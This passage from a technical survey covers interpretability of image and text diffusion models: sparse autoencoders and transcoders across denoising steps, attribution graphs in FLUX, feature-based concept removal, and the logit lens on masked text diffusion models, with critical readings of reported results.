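Suppose one entry of the picture has a true value of 1 and a noise value of 0.5. Late in generation, with weights of 0.8 on the true value and 0.6 on the noise, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network wrongly estimates the noise as 0.6, the predicted true value is (1.1 − 0.36) / 0.8 = 0.925, which is close to 1. Near the start, with weights of 0.1 and 0.995, the same mistake gives a prediction of about 0.005.

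Even an ideal network would predict a vague picture early on. Training penalises the squared error of the noise estimate, so the best prediction is an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. If an entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best prediction is 0, which matches neither. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) shows a first prediction with no visible trace of the final scene. Later predictions look more and more like the finished picture, and *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses them as the background for maps of where a feature is active at each step.

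The predicted image comes from the end of the network, so it cannot show what an earlier layer contributed. The output layer cannot decode an earlier layer's state directly either, because the state may have the wrong shape. In Stable Diffusion's middle block, for example, the state is an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position.

Stable Diffusion also normally runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$, often 7.5:

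$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

With classifier-free guidance, an image generator runs twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once without it, and blends the two results to predict the image. Every layer therefore has two activations per step, and editing only one of them changes only one of the two results being blended.

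### Activations drift with the noise

An SAE typically subtracts one fixed vector from its input before encoding it as features. Suppose one entry of an activation averages +3 at early steps and −3 at late steps. The average over all steps is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the SAE has to use some features just to encode the +3 and the −3. One of these would be active at every early step, whatever the picture shows, and a researcher who looked only at the images that activate it most could easily mistake it for a visual feature.

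Huang and colleagues report that the distribution of activations varies considerably between steps because early inputs are mostly noise. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compared the middle block's activations over 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Activations were similar across the first 10 to 15 steps, and again across a much longer run of later steps, where they differed mainly in scale. The drift also affects transcoders. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained them for the text part of an image generator, and those not given the step number had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

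Activations at different steps also share much of their information. When Yeung and colleagues recorded every tenth step, a linear map from one recorded activation predicted 67 percent of the variance in the next. An SAE trained on several steps together may therefore use many of its features to represent content already present at earlier steps.

### Separate SAEs for each step

Tinaz and colleagues handle the changes between steps by training a separate SAE for each step they study. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps on 200,000 captions. At the first, middle and last steps, they recorded what three blocks in or near the middle of the network add to the residual stream, with and without the prompt. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of step, block and prompt condition. Each SAE has 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 can be active at any position. In the middle block,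 with the prompt and 20 active features, the reconstructions explain only 63 percent of the variance at the first step and 57 percent at the middle and last steps.

The feature labels came from 40,000 more generated images, in which vision models named and outlined the objects. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the object's outlined area. The threshold was an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, where IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

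With these labels, they could predict where an object would appear. For each position, they turned the labels of the most active features into a word vector, and marked the position as "dog" if that vector was close enough to the one for "dog". At the very first step, predictions from the middle block reached an average IoU of 0.26. Two regions of equal size with this score share about 41 percent of their area, so the prediction gives only a rough location, but the predicted clean image shows much less at that step. The score barely rose after the middle step, although the features kept becoming more specific. In one picture of a church, the mask for "church" left out the doors and windows at the last step, which suggests that features for those parts had become the most active there.

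The early layout is less surprising given that the sampler was deterministic, so the starting noise and the prompt already determine the whole picture. The finding is that part of a single pass through the network makes the layout readable. Tinaz and colleagues do not report how well the layout could be guessed from where such objects usually appear (the sky at the top, people near the centre), which would be a useful baseline.

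They did not trace style in the same way, and their evidence that it comes later is from interventions. They also saw features that were active fairly evenly over the whole picture at all three steps, and suggest that these represent style, setting or mood.

### Changing layout and style at different stages

To move an object, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of its features inside one quadrant of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is what the block adds at position $(i,j)$, $f_c$ the direction of feature $c$, and $S$ the chosen quadrant, then

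$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_c f_c & \text{inside } S \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

They tried this with ten objects and four quadrants. To change the style, they added one feature's direction at every position, using features for cartoons, for sea and sand, and for paintings. They compared edits in the first 40 percent of generation, the next 40 percent and the last 20 percent.

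| Stage of the edit | Object ends up in the chosen quadrant | Picture moves towards the chosen style | Change caused by the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25 percent for the quadrants. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. (The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. The values here follow its table.)

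Style edits in the early stage rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. In the middle stage, style edits produced a cartoon look without moving the objects. An attempt to move a book at that stage turned a teacup into a book instead. Edits in the final stage changed only small details of texture.

The style percentages make the edits look more effective than they are, because an edit counts as a success if it raises the picture's similarity to the style's labels at all, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A random change would presumably do so about half the time, and final-stage edits count as successes in 78 percent of cases while barely changing the picture. The average rise in similarity is more informative. It is 0.021 in the middle stage, 0.007 in the early stage and 0.006 in the final stage. But Tinaz and colleagues chose the three style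 features by inspecting images for the middle-step SAE, then found counterparts in the other SAEs by comparing labels, which may favor the middle stage.

The layout edits differed in strength as well as timing, with the factor $\beta$ set to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Tinaz and colleagues think the early edits need to be so strong because information can bypass them through the network's skip connections and the run with the empty prompt. The middle edits might have moved more objects with $\beta$ at 4,000, but they were already distorting the picture at 400.

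The order itself is probably right, because work without SAEs also supports it. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which layout forms first, then content, and finally material and style.

### Features from a one-step generator

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four steps. They trained SAEs on four of the eleven blocks that read the prompt, using 1.5 million captions and one-step runs, which have no drift between steps. They then applied the SAEs, without retraining, to four-step runs and to the slower Stable Diffusion XL. The explained variance stayed high in both cases. After a quick change at the start, the active features stayed largely the same from one step to the next.

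So a dictionary from one step is still of some use at the others, despite drift. However, the overlap between steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because features that are active in every picture would overlap too. Tinaz and colleagues found some that respond to a particular corner or edge whatever the image shows. Measuring how much the active features of two different pictures overlap at the same step would show how much of the stability comes from content.

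The blocks of SDXL Turbo seem to specialise. After ablating them and editing features by hand, Surkov and colleagues proposed that one block sets the composition, another adds local details, and a third fills in colour, texture and style. When the model generates an image in a single step, the order that other generators follow over several steps appears across its layers. The middle block had little effect on the image, although Tinaz and colleagues edited layout through the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

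Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark to compare SAEs with simpler methods. It has 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a prompt for a cute bunny and the same prompt with a pig. They ran both prompts from the same noise, inserted SAE features from the area of the pig into the bunny's run, and measured how well the new image fit the pig prompt and how much it had changed. They then did the same with single neurons and with the area's raw activations.

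For a given amount of change, edits using SAE features matched the target prompt more closely than edits using raw activations in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. But Surkov and colleagues call the raw-activation method "highly effective", and the SAE edit approaches it as they transfer more features. The SAE gives finer control over how much to transfer, but it doesn't produce effects that raw activations can't.

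### One dictionary for all steps

Instead of borrowing a dictionary from a single step, one can train it on all of them. Cywiński and Deja pool activations from all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and do not give the SAE the step number. Huang and colleagues do provide it. Their design, TIDE, first adjusts each activation $x$ with a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

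In the earlier example, a shift of −3 at early steps and +3 at late steps would remove the drift before the SAE has to represent it. The scale and shift start from values the generator uses to adapt its layers to each step.

Huang and colleagues tested TIDE on PixArt, an image generator built from transformer layers, and averaged the results over its 28 layers. On new data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0123 for an ordinary SAE to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions rose from 0.935 to 0.944. A much simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of the image positions, raised the similarity to 0.962 without using any information about the denoising step, and adding TIDE raised it only to 0.964. Huang and colleagues call the improvements slight, although they also report much faster training.

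Yeung and colleagues address repetition as well as drift. They record six steps, normalise each one separately, and fit a linear map that predicts each activation $a_i$ from the one before. The SAE then receives the first activation and, for each later step, only the part that the map failed to predict:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad z = [\,a_0,\, r_1,\, \dots,\, r_5\,]$$

This method is called a residualised temporal SAE. Suppose a patch of grass appears in the image at the second recorded step and stays. Its strength over the six steps is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the map predicts that each value carries over to the next step, subtracting the predictions leaves residuals of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so a feature can encode when the grass appeared without encoding its continued presence. Undoing the subtraction turns each feature back into a direction for every step, so a researcher can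 follow it through the whole run.

In the trained SAE, 64 percent of features had at least 60 percent of their change at a single transition between steps, compared with 4 percent in an SAE trained on the six raw activations joined together. Part of this gap arises because the measure of change uses the same linear maps. When change is measured as the plain difference between steps, the figures are 59 and 37 percent.

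The main test is whether the features reveal when something changed. Yeung and colleagues took 290 of the prompt pairs from Surkov and colleagues' benchmark and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four steps. They then used a linear classifier to identify the step from the difference in feature strengths between the switched and unswitched runs. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

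| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained: activations | Variance explained: residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE per step, trained on residuals | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Residualised temporal SAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| One SAE on pooled steps | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |
| One SAE on joined raw activations | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
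| Raw activations, no SAE | 51% | 36% (five entries) | – | – |

When all features are used, the separate SAEs are by far the best at identifying the denoising step, because each of their features belongs to one step. However, researchers can't follow a feature from one step to the next without matching the dictionaries afterwards, which Tinaz and colleagues had to do by comparing labels. Among the designs that don't need this matching, the residualised SAE is clearly best at identifying the step. When Yeung and colleagues read the step directly from the five features that changed most, without a classifier, the residualised SAE was right in 60 percent of cases, against 25 percent for the SAE on joined raw activations.

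Raw activations beat the residualised SAE when the classifier could use all of its inputs, so the SAE loses some of the timing information. The residualised SAE is also worse at what people usually want from an SAE, since it explains less of the activations than the pooled SAE does, and five of its features did not predict the type of edit (0.51, where 0.5 is chance). For steering, most of the differences between designs were within the margin of error.

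Yeung and colleagues also compared their design with a TIDE-style SAE on a diffusion transformer, switching the class of the image at one of three steps. The two SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well. The residualised SAE identified the step where the class changed in 80 percent of cases, and the TIDE-style SAE did so in 51 percent. With five features, the figures were 62 and 54 percent. Residuals are designed to capture timing, so this result is weak evidence about which design has the more meaningful features. A plain SAE for a given step may work just as well if the only goal is to find out what the picture contains at that step.

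### Using features to remove a concept

Cywiński and Deja use SAE features to stop a generator from producing a particular object or style. Since their SAE does not receive the step number, they bring the step in when choosing features. With $\mu_{i,t}$ for the average strength of feature $i$ at step $t$, in pictures with and without the concept $c$, the score is

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_{i,t}(\text{with } c)}{\sum_j \mu_{j,t}(\text{with } c)} - \frac{\mu_{i,t}(\text{without } c)}{\sum_j \mu_{j,t}(\text{without } c)}$$

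If a feature supplies 4 percent of the total activity at some step in pictures of cats and 0.5 percent in other pictures, its score is the difference, 0.035. During generation, the method multiplies the strengths of only the highest-scoring features, on average about two per object, by a negative number.

Their benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, has 50 styles and 20 objects. Its overall score averages three rates: how often a classifier no longer recognises the removed concept, how often it still recognises other concepts of the same kind, and how often it still recognises concepts of the other kind (objects, if the removed concept is a style). *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds results for a newer SAE method, SAEParate, and for SAeUron with longer training.

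| Method | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, first version of the paper | 97.9% | 83.7% |
| SAeUron, later published results | 97.5% | 89.4% |
| SAeUron, trained for longer | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| SAEParate | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| SalUn, which retrains part of the generator | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| ESD, which also retrains the generator | 91.2% | 64.1% |

SAeUron beat all nine earlier methods in the comparison on styles, but did not beat SalUn on objects. It also remained effective when Cywiński and Deja searched for a short string of tokens that would bring the removed concept back, an attack that made the other methods much less effective. The test conditions were favourable because the generator had extra training on the benchmark's styles and objects, and the prompts used to train the SAE named the same ones. Removal was less accurate on concepts that the SAE had not seen.

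Cywiński and Deja also checked whether the selected features identify the object in a picture. A simple classifier did well with them at most steps, but it also did clearly better than chance with the same number of random features. They take this as proof that the SAE has learned meaningful features. It could equally mean that information about the object is spread over many features. In that case, reading an object from a feature would not show that the feature is the generator's own representation of it.

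### Does a feature that steers an image describe the computation?

Adding a feature's direction shows how later layers respond to it, but the generator may never produce that direction at that strength or in that place. To show that the generator relies on a feature, a researcher should remove it where it is naturally active and compare the result with removing something else of the same size.

The edits in these studies usually go much further than removing a feature. Multiplying a feature's strength by zero would remove it, but SAeUron multiplies it by a negative number, which adds the feature's opposite. In a case study of single features, Surkov and colleagues switch a feature off by subtracting six times its natural contribution, although subtracting it once would be enough.

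*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how often removing a concept leaves visible artefacts in pictures. A vision-language model, whose judgements two user studies checked, found them in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures. The share fell to 16.3 percent when the edit replaced the patches containing the concept with patches of normal activations. For *SAEmnesia* (2025), a variant that trains its SAE with supervision, it fell from 49.8 to 15.5 percent, and for an SAE on SDXL Turbo from 61 to 8 percent. The artefacts probably appear because negative multipliers push activations outside their normal range. A classifier may therefore miss the removed concept partly because the picture is damaged. As the paper's title suggests, SAEs may be better for finding a concept than for changing it.

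Intervening with random directions of equal size, as Bush and colleagues did on the Sokoban network, would help separate a feature's specific effect from the effect of any disturbance that large. In a less disruptive test, Huang and colleagues replaced PixArt's activations with TIDE's reconstructions and found that the denoising error stayed close to the original. The dictionary as a whole therefore keeps most of the information that later layers use. But this doesn't show that any single feature is a unit of the computation, or which earlier features produce it.

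## Can circuits be traced through an image generator?

A circuit shows which earlier features produce a given feature. Work on image generators began with the simpler question of where a model stores knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the embedding of one word in the prompt, such as a painter's name, so that the picture no longer matched it. Then they restored one layer at a time from a normal run and measured how well the picture matched the prompt again. In the denoising network, many layers could repair the picture, but different attributes depended on different layers. For example, the first self-attention layer repaired style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, which turns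 the prompt into vectors, a single layer worked for every attribute. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) later found no such single layer in Stable Diffusion XL or in DeepFloyd, another generator.

These results show which layers matter but don't trace a circuit, because testing layers one by one doesn't show what one layer passes to another. Basu and colleagues restored each layer at every denoising step at once, so their results also don't show at which step a layer matters. And a restored layer's output includes the effects of whatever earlier layers computed in the normal run, so the knowledge may not be stored in that layer.

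### Linking features across an MLP

Mazur and colleagues trace connections between features with DifFRACT, a method they developed mainly on the generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This model makes a picture in four denoising steps, numbered 0 to 3. In its first 19 blocks, the prompt and the picture have separate residual streams and MLPs, and exchange information only through attention. In the remaining 38 blocks, the two streams run together through the same weights.

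Researchers can use an SAE to find features in such a model but cannot easily trace the connections between them, because an MLP lies between one layer's features and the next. Suppose a neuron in the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two SAE features. If $a$ is 1, the neuron's output is 0 when $b$ is 0, and 1 when $b$ is 1. The first feature's contribution therefore depends on the second. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, so a researcher would have to estimate each connection again for every input.

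In a transcoder, only the strength of each feature's response is nonlinear. That strength is fixed for a given run, so the feature adds a known vector to the stream, which a researcher can trace forward.

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 blocks. The MLPs they imitate do not receive the step number, but their inputs change with the noise. Each transcoder therefore rescales and shifts its input according to the step before computing its features, as the TIDE autoencoder does. The researchers tested this adjustment in two layers, where it improved the text transcoders but made no difference to the image transcoders.

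At the same sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly more so, which means that using them to link features did not reduce accuracy. They still don't reproduce the MLPs exactly. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, the generated images kept their composition and the placement of objects, but textures and small details changed.

### Making the contributions add up

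Transcoders remove one obstacle to tracing, but attention and normalisation are nonlinear too. Mazur and colleagues deal with this by running the model once on a given prompt and step, then freezing three things at their values in that run:

- the attention patterns, so that each head takes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads
- the number by which each normalisation layer divides its input
- the error of each transcoder, which they add back to its output

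The frozen model gives the same output as the original on that input, apart from rounding. As long as the same features stay active, every remaining path from one feature to another is linear. The contribution of a source feature $u$ to a target feature $v$ is then

$$A_{u \to v} = z_u\,(g_u \odot \gamma_u)^{\top} f_u, \qquad h_v - b_v = \sum_u A_{u \to v}$$

Here $z_u$ is the strength of the source, $f_u$ is the direction it writes, and $\gamma_u$ is the model's scaling of that MLP's output. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient $g_u$ measures how the target responds to a change in the stream just after the source's block. On the right, $h_v$ is the target's strength before the ReLU, and $b_v$ contains everything that does not depend on the sources. The sum also includes the transcoder errors and the embeddings that enter the first block.

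For example, suppose $h_v - b_v$ is 2.0 for a feature that responds to red areas. The contributions might be 1.8 from a text feature for red objects, −0.8 from a feature for the word "white", 0.7 from the starting embeddings and 0.3 from the errors, which add up to exactly 2.0.

These contributions exactly divide up a value from an unmodified run, whereas attribution patching estimates what would happen if a component changed. Removing a feature from the real model could shift attention patterns and switch other features on or off, and the frozen model doesn't capture these effects.

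Mazur and colleagues therefore checked 86 graphs against the original generator. In each graph, they removed 30 influential features one at a time, at a single position, and recorded how the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in graphs for text features, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They cite 0.72 for a similar test on a language model.

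### Growing a graph and cutting it down

A single backward pass finds everything that contributes to one feature. But each contributor has contributors of its own, and a feature counts separately at each of the 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Tracing every path would take too many passes, so Mazur and colleagues limited each graph to 1,000 passes.

They begin with the target and record every source whose contribution exceeds a small threshold. Each source gets a score for how strongly it feeds the features already traced, with more weight on features that strongly affect the target. The 50 highest-scoring sources each get a backward pass, which reveals more sources, and the process repeats until it reaches the limit. Features that never got a pass go into separate error nodes, so their contributions still count.

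The median graph took 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times of between a few seconds and two minutes for transcoder graphs in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The many image positions probably account for part of the difference.

The resulting graph for an image feature has a median of about 10,400 nodes, far too many to read. Merging all the positions of the same feature reduces this to 900, but can hide effects that cancel, because a contribution of +1 at one position and −1 at another becomes 0. Pruning then keeps the most influential features in each stream, up to 80 percent of that stream's influence, followed by the links that make up 98 percent. Treating the streams separately prevents the features of one from displacing those of the other. About 310 nodes and 16,000 links remain, and the researchers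 group related features by hand to form a hypothesis.

The pruned graphs are fairly complete for text features, where other features supply 84 percent of what the target receives. They are much less complete for image features, where other features supply only 46 percent. Error nodes supply another 30 percent and the starting embeddings 12 percent, while thresholds and pruning remove the rest.

### From the prompt to the picture

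To see how the graphs change during generation, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature at all four steps, producing 80 graphs. They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1[dev], which has the same architecture but takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. For these models they used the steps whose noise levels matched the original four. The table shows the average share of contributions that came from the image stream.

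| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| About 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| About 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| About 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

In FLUX.1[schnell], the share of links that cross between the two streams also fell, from 14.9 to 2.0 percent. Earlier work had found that image generators rely on the prompt mostly at the start, and Mazur and colleagues note that an image stream made of pure noise can contribute little. The new results are more specific. By the last step, for instance, most image-side links to targets in layer 12 started in layers 0, 1 or 4 to 7, and almost none started in layers 2 or 3.

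The prompt can still matter in later steps when the image share is high. By step 3 the partly denoised picture already contains a cat because of the prompt, but the graph includes that cat in the image's share.

An intervention supports the shift. On 12 prompts with three random seeds each, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the strengths of a group of text features for "cat" by −30, which adds thirty times the opposite of their normal contribution. Doing this at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the pictures, while doing it at steps 2 and 3 removed it from none of the 36. The early result may be partly due to the size of the multiplier. The late result is more convincing, because even a multiplier that large failed to remove the cat.

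### What the graphs add to single features

A researcher could have found the cat features without a graph by searching for features active on the word "cat". The other case studies test whether the graph leads to features that this simple search would miss.

For ten of these experiments, annotators compared an original picture with an edited one from the same seed and answered a fixed question without knowing which edit they were seeing. Five experiments had three annotators and the other five had one. A vision-language model then labelled all the pictures again. Every comparison had the same direction with the model's labels, but some effects were much smaller.

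For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph of a "baseball bat" feature includes context features, which are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove" but not on "baseball bat" itself. According to the annotators, suppressing five of these context features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat in 87.5 percent of pictures. Suppressing five features for the bat itself had this effect in only 27.1 percent of pictures, and more often replaced or removed the object. However, the vision-language model classified the bat as clear in many of the altered pictures, and its figure for suppressing the context features was 37.5 percent.

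Graphs also contain negative links. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and has many negative links in the graph of a cat feature, so Mazur and colleagues suspected that it suppresses cats in pictures of dogs. Reversing this feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures, and suppressing only the dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 percent of pictures. But the combined edit used a multiplier of −20 on the dog features, compared with −60 when they were edited alone, so, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not isolate the suspected suppressor's effect. Editing the dog features alone at −20 would help isolate it.

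In another case, the graph helped identify a better place to intervene. A feature in layer 12 responds to reflections, and its graph shows one dominant source, a similar feature in layer 11. Suppressing the layer-12 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 48 pictures, and the water or mirror itself stayed intact in 18 of them. Suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or weakened it in 44 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38. Applying the same multiplier to two other layer-11 features, which contributed very little to the layer-12 feature, changed none of 85 pictures. This control is useful but incomplete, because the same multiplier has a smaller effect on a feature that is only weakly active.

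Some interventions failed. In the prompt "a room without a cat", amplifying the text features for emptiness, which are active on the word "without", raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 percent. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that the negation does not reach the image. The result could also mean that the emptiness features represent empty rooms in general, not the absence of a cat.

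### Correcting a colour the model expects

FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph of an image feature for red, text features that associate the object with red contribute positively and features for the requested colour contribute negatively, but the positive contributions often outweigh the negative ones. For prompts requesting a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, suppressing the red feature alone corrected a minority of images. Suppressing it together with three associated text features from the graph corrected at least 26 of 30 images for each prompt.

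Suppressing four features instead of one might help however the four are chosen, so Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three additional features, using eight prompts, 30 seeds and a multiplier of −80. They repeated the test on both other generators, where only the vision-language model labelled the results. The table uses that model's labels for all three generators and includes only cases where the original picture was labelled as having the wrong colour, red. Each cell gives the share of pictures with the requested colour, then the share in which the object was no longer recognisable.

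| How they chose the companions | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | 21.6% / 0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 52.3% / 0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Most active compared with neutral wording | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
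| From the graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

On FLUX.1[schnell], using the graph to choose companions for the red feature works barely better than choosing features that are active together with it. The human annotator, who labelled all the pictures, found the requested colour in 82.1 percent of those made with the graph's companions and 76.7 percent of those made with the co-active features, a difference that is not statistically significant. The annotator saw fewer destroyed objects with the graph (13.8 against 21.7 percent), but the vision-language model's labels show no significant difference in destroyed objects. The test may also favour the graph slightly, because its companions had already succeeded on three of the eight prompts.

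The gaps are much larger on the other two models, where the researchers searched for the features again using rules fixed in advance. These gaps are the best evidence so far that tracing helps to choose an intervention. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's companions still destroyed a third of the objects. On FLUX.1[schnell], they destroyed the object in every picture for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", perhaps because redness helps make a strawberry recognisable.

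### What one graph leaves out

Each graph explains one feature in one layer at one step, not the whole image. In FLUX.1[schnell], the transcoders cover 16 of 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues say that transcoders for the 38 shared blocks would have exceeded their computing budget. The edits are more general in one respect, since their effects pass through all the later blocks before anyone judges the image, but the graphs cannot show what happens in those blocks.

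Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what a head carries from the prompt to the picture but not why it attends where it does. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) addresses this second question by describing attention heads that pass words such as "above" to the image positions. The match between the word and each position varies smoothly across the picture and, for "above", is strongest at the top. Later heads use this information to place the object. A full account of how a model handles a prompt like "a cat above a box" would need both kinds of analysis.

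The case studies also come from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose the graphs before knowing whether the intervention would work, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes. The search shows that some graphs lead to useful predictions, but it does not measure how often a graph for a randomly chosen feature would do so.

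### The missing links between steps

A graph for step 3 goes back only as far as the partly denoised picture that enters that step. If the cat's eyes at step 3 depend on a face that formed at step 1, the graph shows only that the eyes depend on the incoming picture. No published work appears to trace a feature through the network from one denoising step to the next.

Features at different steps could in principle be linked, because with a deterministic sampler a gradient can pass from a feature at step 3 to the output of step 2. In FLUX.1[schnell], the gradient would then have to go back through 41 blocks that have no transcoders before reaching any feature. The unexplained share would probably grow with every step the link crossed.

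Some methods give a feature the same identity at every step, which would make such links easier to describe. Yeung and colleagues' temporal autoencoder represents each feature as a path through all the recorded steps, and *SharedSAE* (2026) learns a single dictionary for several blocks and the whole denoising process. But the same feature appearing at two steps does not show that one occurrence caused the other, because the prompt could have caused both.

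In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) infer links between steps from statistics. They trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1[schnell] at three noise levels, then applied a causal discovery algorithm to the feature strengths. Such algorithms search for pairs of variables that remain related after accounting for others. In one graph, a feature for a cat's whole face at high noise connects to one for the centre of the face at medium noise, and to features for the eyes and mouth at low noise.

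The interventions fit this coarse-to-fine order. Switching off the most active feature changed the picture by 0.220 on the LPIPS scale at high noise, 0.020 at medium noise and 0.002 at low noise. Amplifying the whole-face feature altered the entire face and the fur, while amplifying the eye feature altered only the eyes.

These results show that features at different steps control different amounts of the picture, which would be true even if the individual links were wrong. A prompt about a cat could activate both the face feature and the eye feature without either affecting the other, and the algorithm can account only for measured causes. The theory behind the graph also treats a whole as the effect of its parts, so a face results from eyes and a mouth in the right arrangement. The generator works in the opposite order, settling the face before the details of the eyes. One could test a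 link directly by switching off the face feature at the early step and measuring whether the eye feature later weakens more than features that the graph does not link to the face feature.

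## Do the logit lens and sparse autoencoders work on text diffusion models?

A text diffusion model, like an image generator, passes only its output from one denoising step to the next. But this output is text, and the model's output layer scores every token in a vocabulary, so researchers can use the logit lens again. At every layer and denoising step, the lens can show what a masked position would become, rather than what the next token would be.

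### A reading for every layer and step

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, applied the lens to LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million parameters and twelve layers each. At every denoising step $k$, they took the state $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ and found its highest-scoring token:

$$\hat y^{\,i}_{\ell,k} = \arg\max\big(h^{\,i}_{\ell,k}\,W_U\big)$$

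They then measured agreement, the share of positions where this token is the one in the finished text. Plotted over layers and steps, agreement forms a surface that shows where and when the model's predictions take shape. (Other researchers have read single components of Dream in a similar way while looking for circuits.)

Dream's predictions need to be shifted by one position because the model inherited next-token alignment from Qwen2.5. Its state at position 6 predicts the word at position 7, so comparing that state with the word at position 6 would make correct predictions look wrong.

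MDLM and SEDD need a different adjustment because, unlike LLaDA and Dream, they receive the noise level $\sigma$ as an input. Their output layer uses it to rescale and shift the state before scoring the tokens. A conditioned lens does the same:

$$\mathrm{ConditionedLens}(h_\ell, \sigma) = \Big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\odot\big(1 + \text{scale}(\sigma)\big) + \text{shift}(\sigma)\Big)\,W_U$$

On MDLM, agreement never rose above about 8 percent with the plain lens but reached 87 percent with the conditioned lens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MDLM's states are essentially unreadable without the noise level. However, their plain lens omits the entire final normalisation, including the part that doesn't depend on noise, so either omission could explain the low agreement. Running the full output layer with a wrong noise level would distinguish these explanations. On SEDD, which has the same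 architecture but a different training loss, the plain lens reached 72 percent and the conditioned lens 86 percent.

### Do predictions form gradually or abruptly?

In the two small models, agreement rose gradually with both depth and time. The table shows the conditioned lens on MDLM over 128 steps:

| Layer | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
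| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
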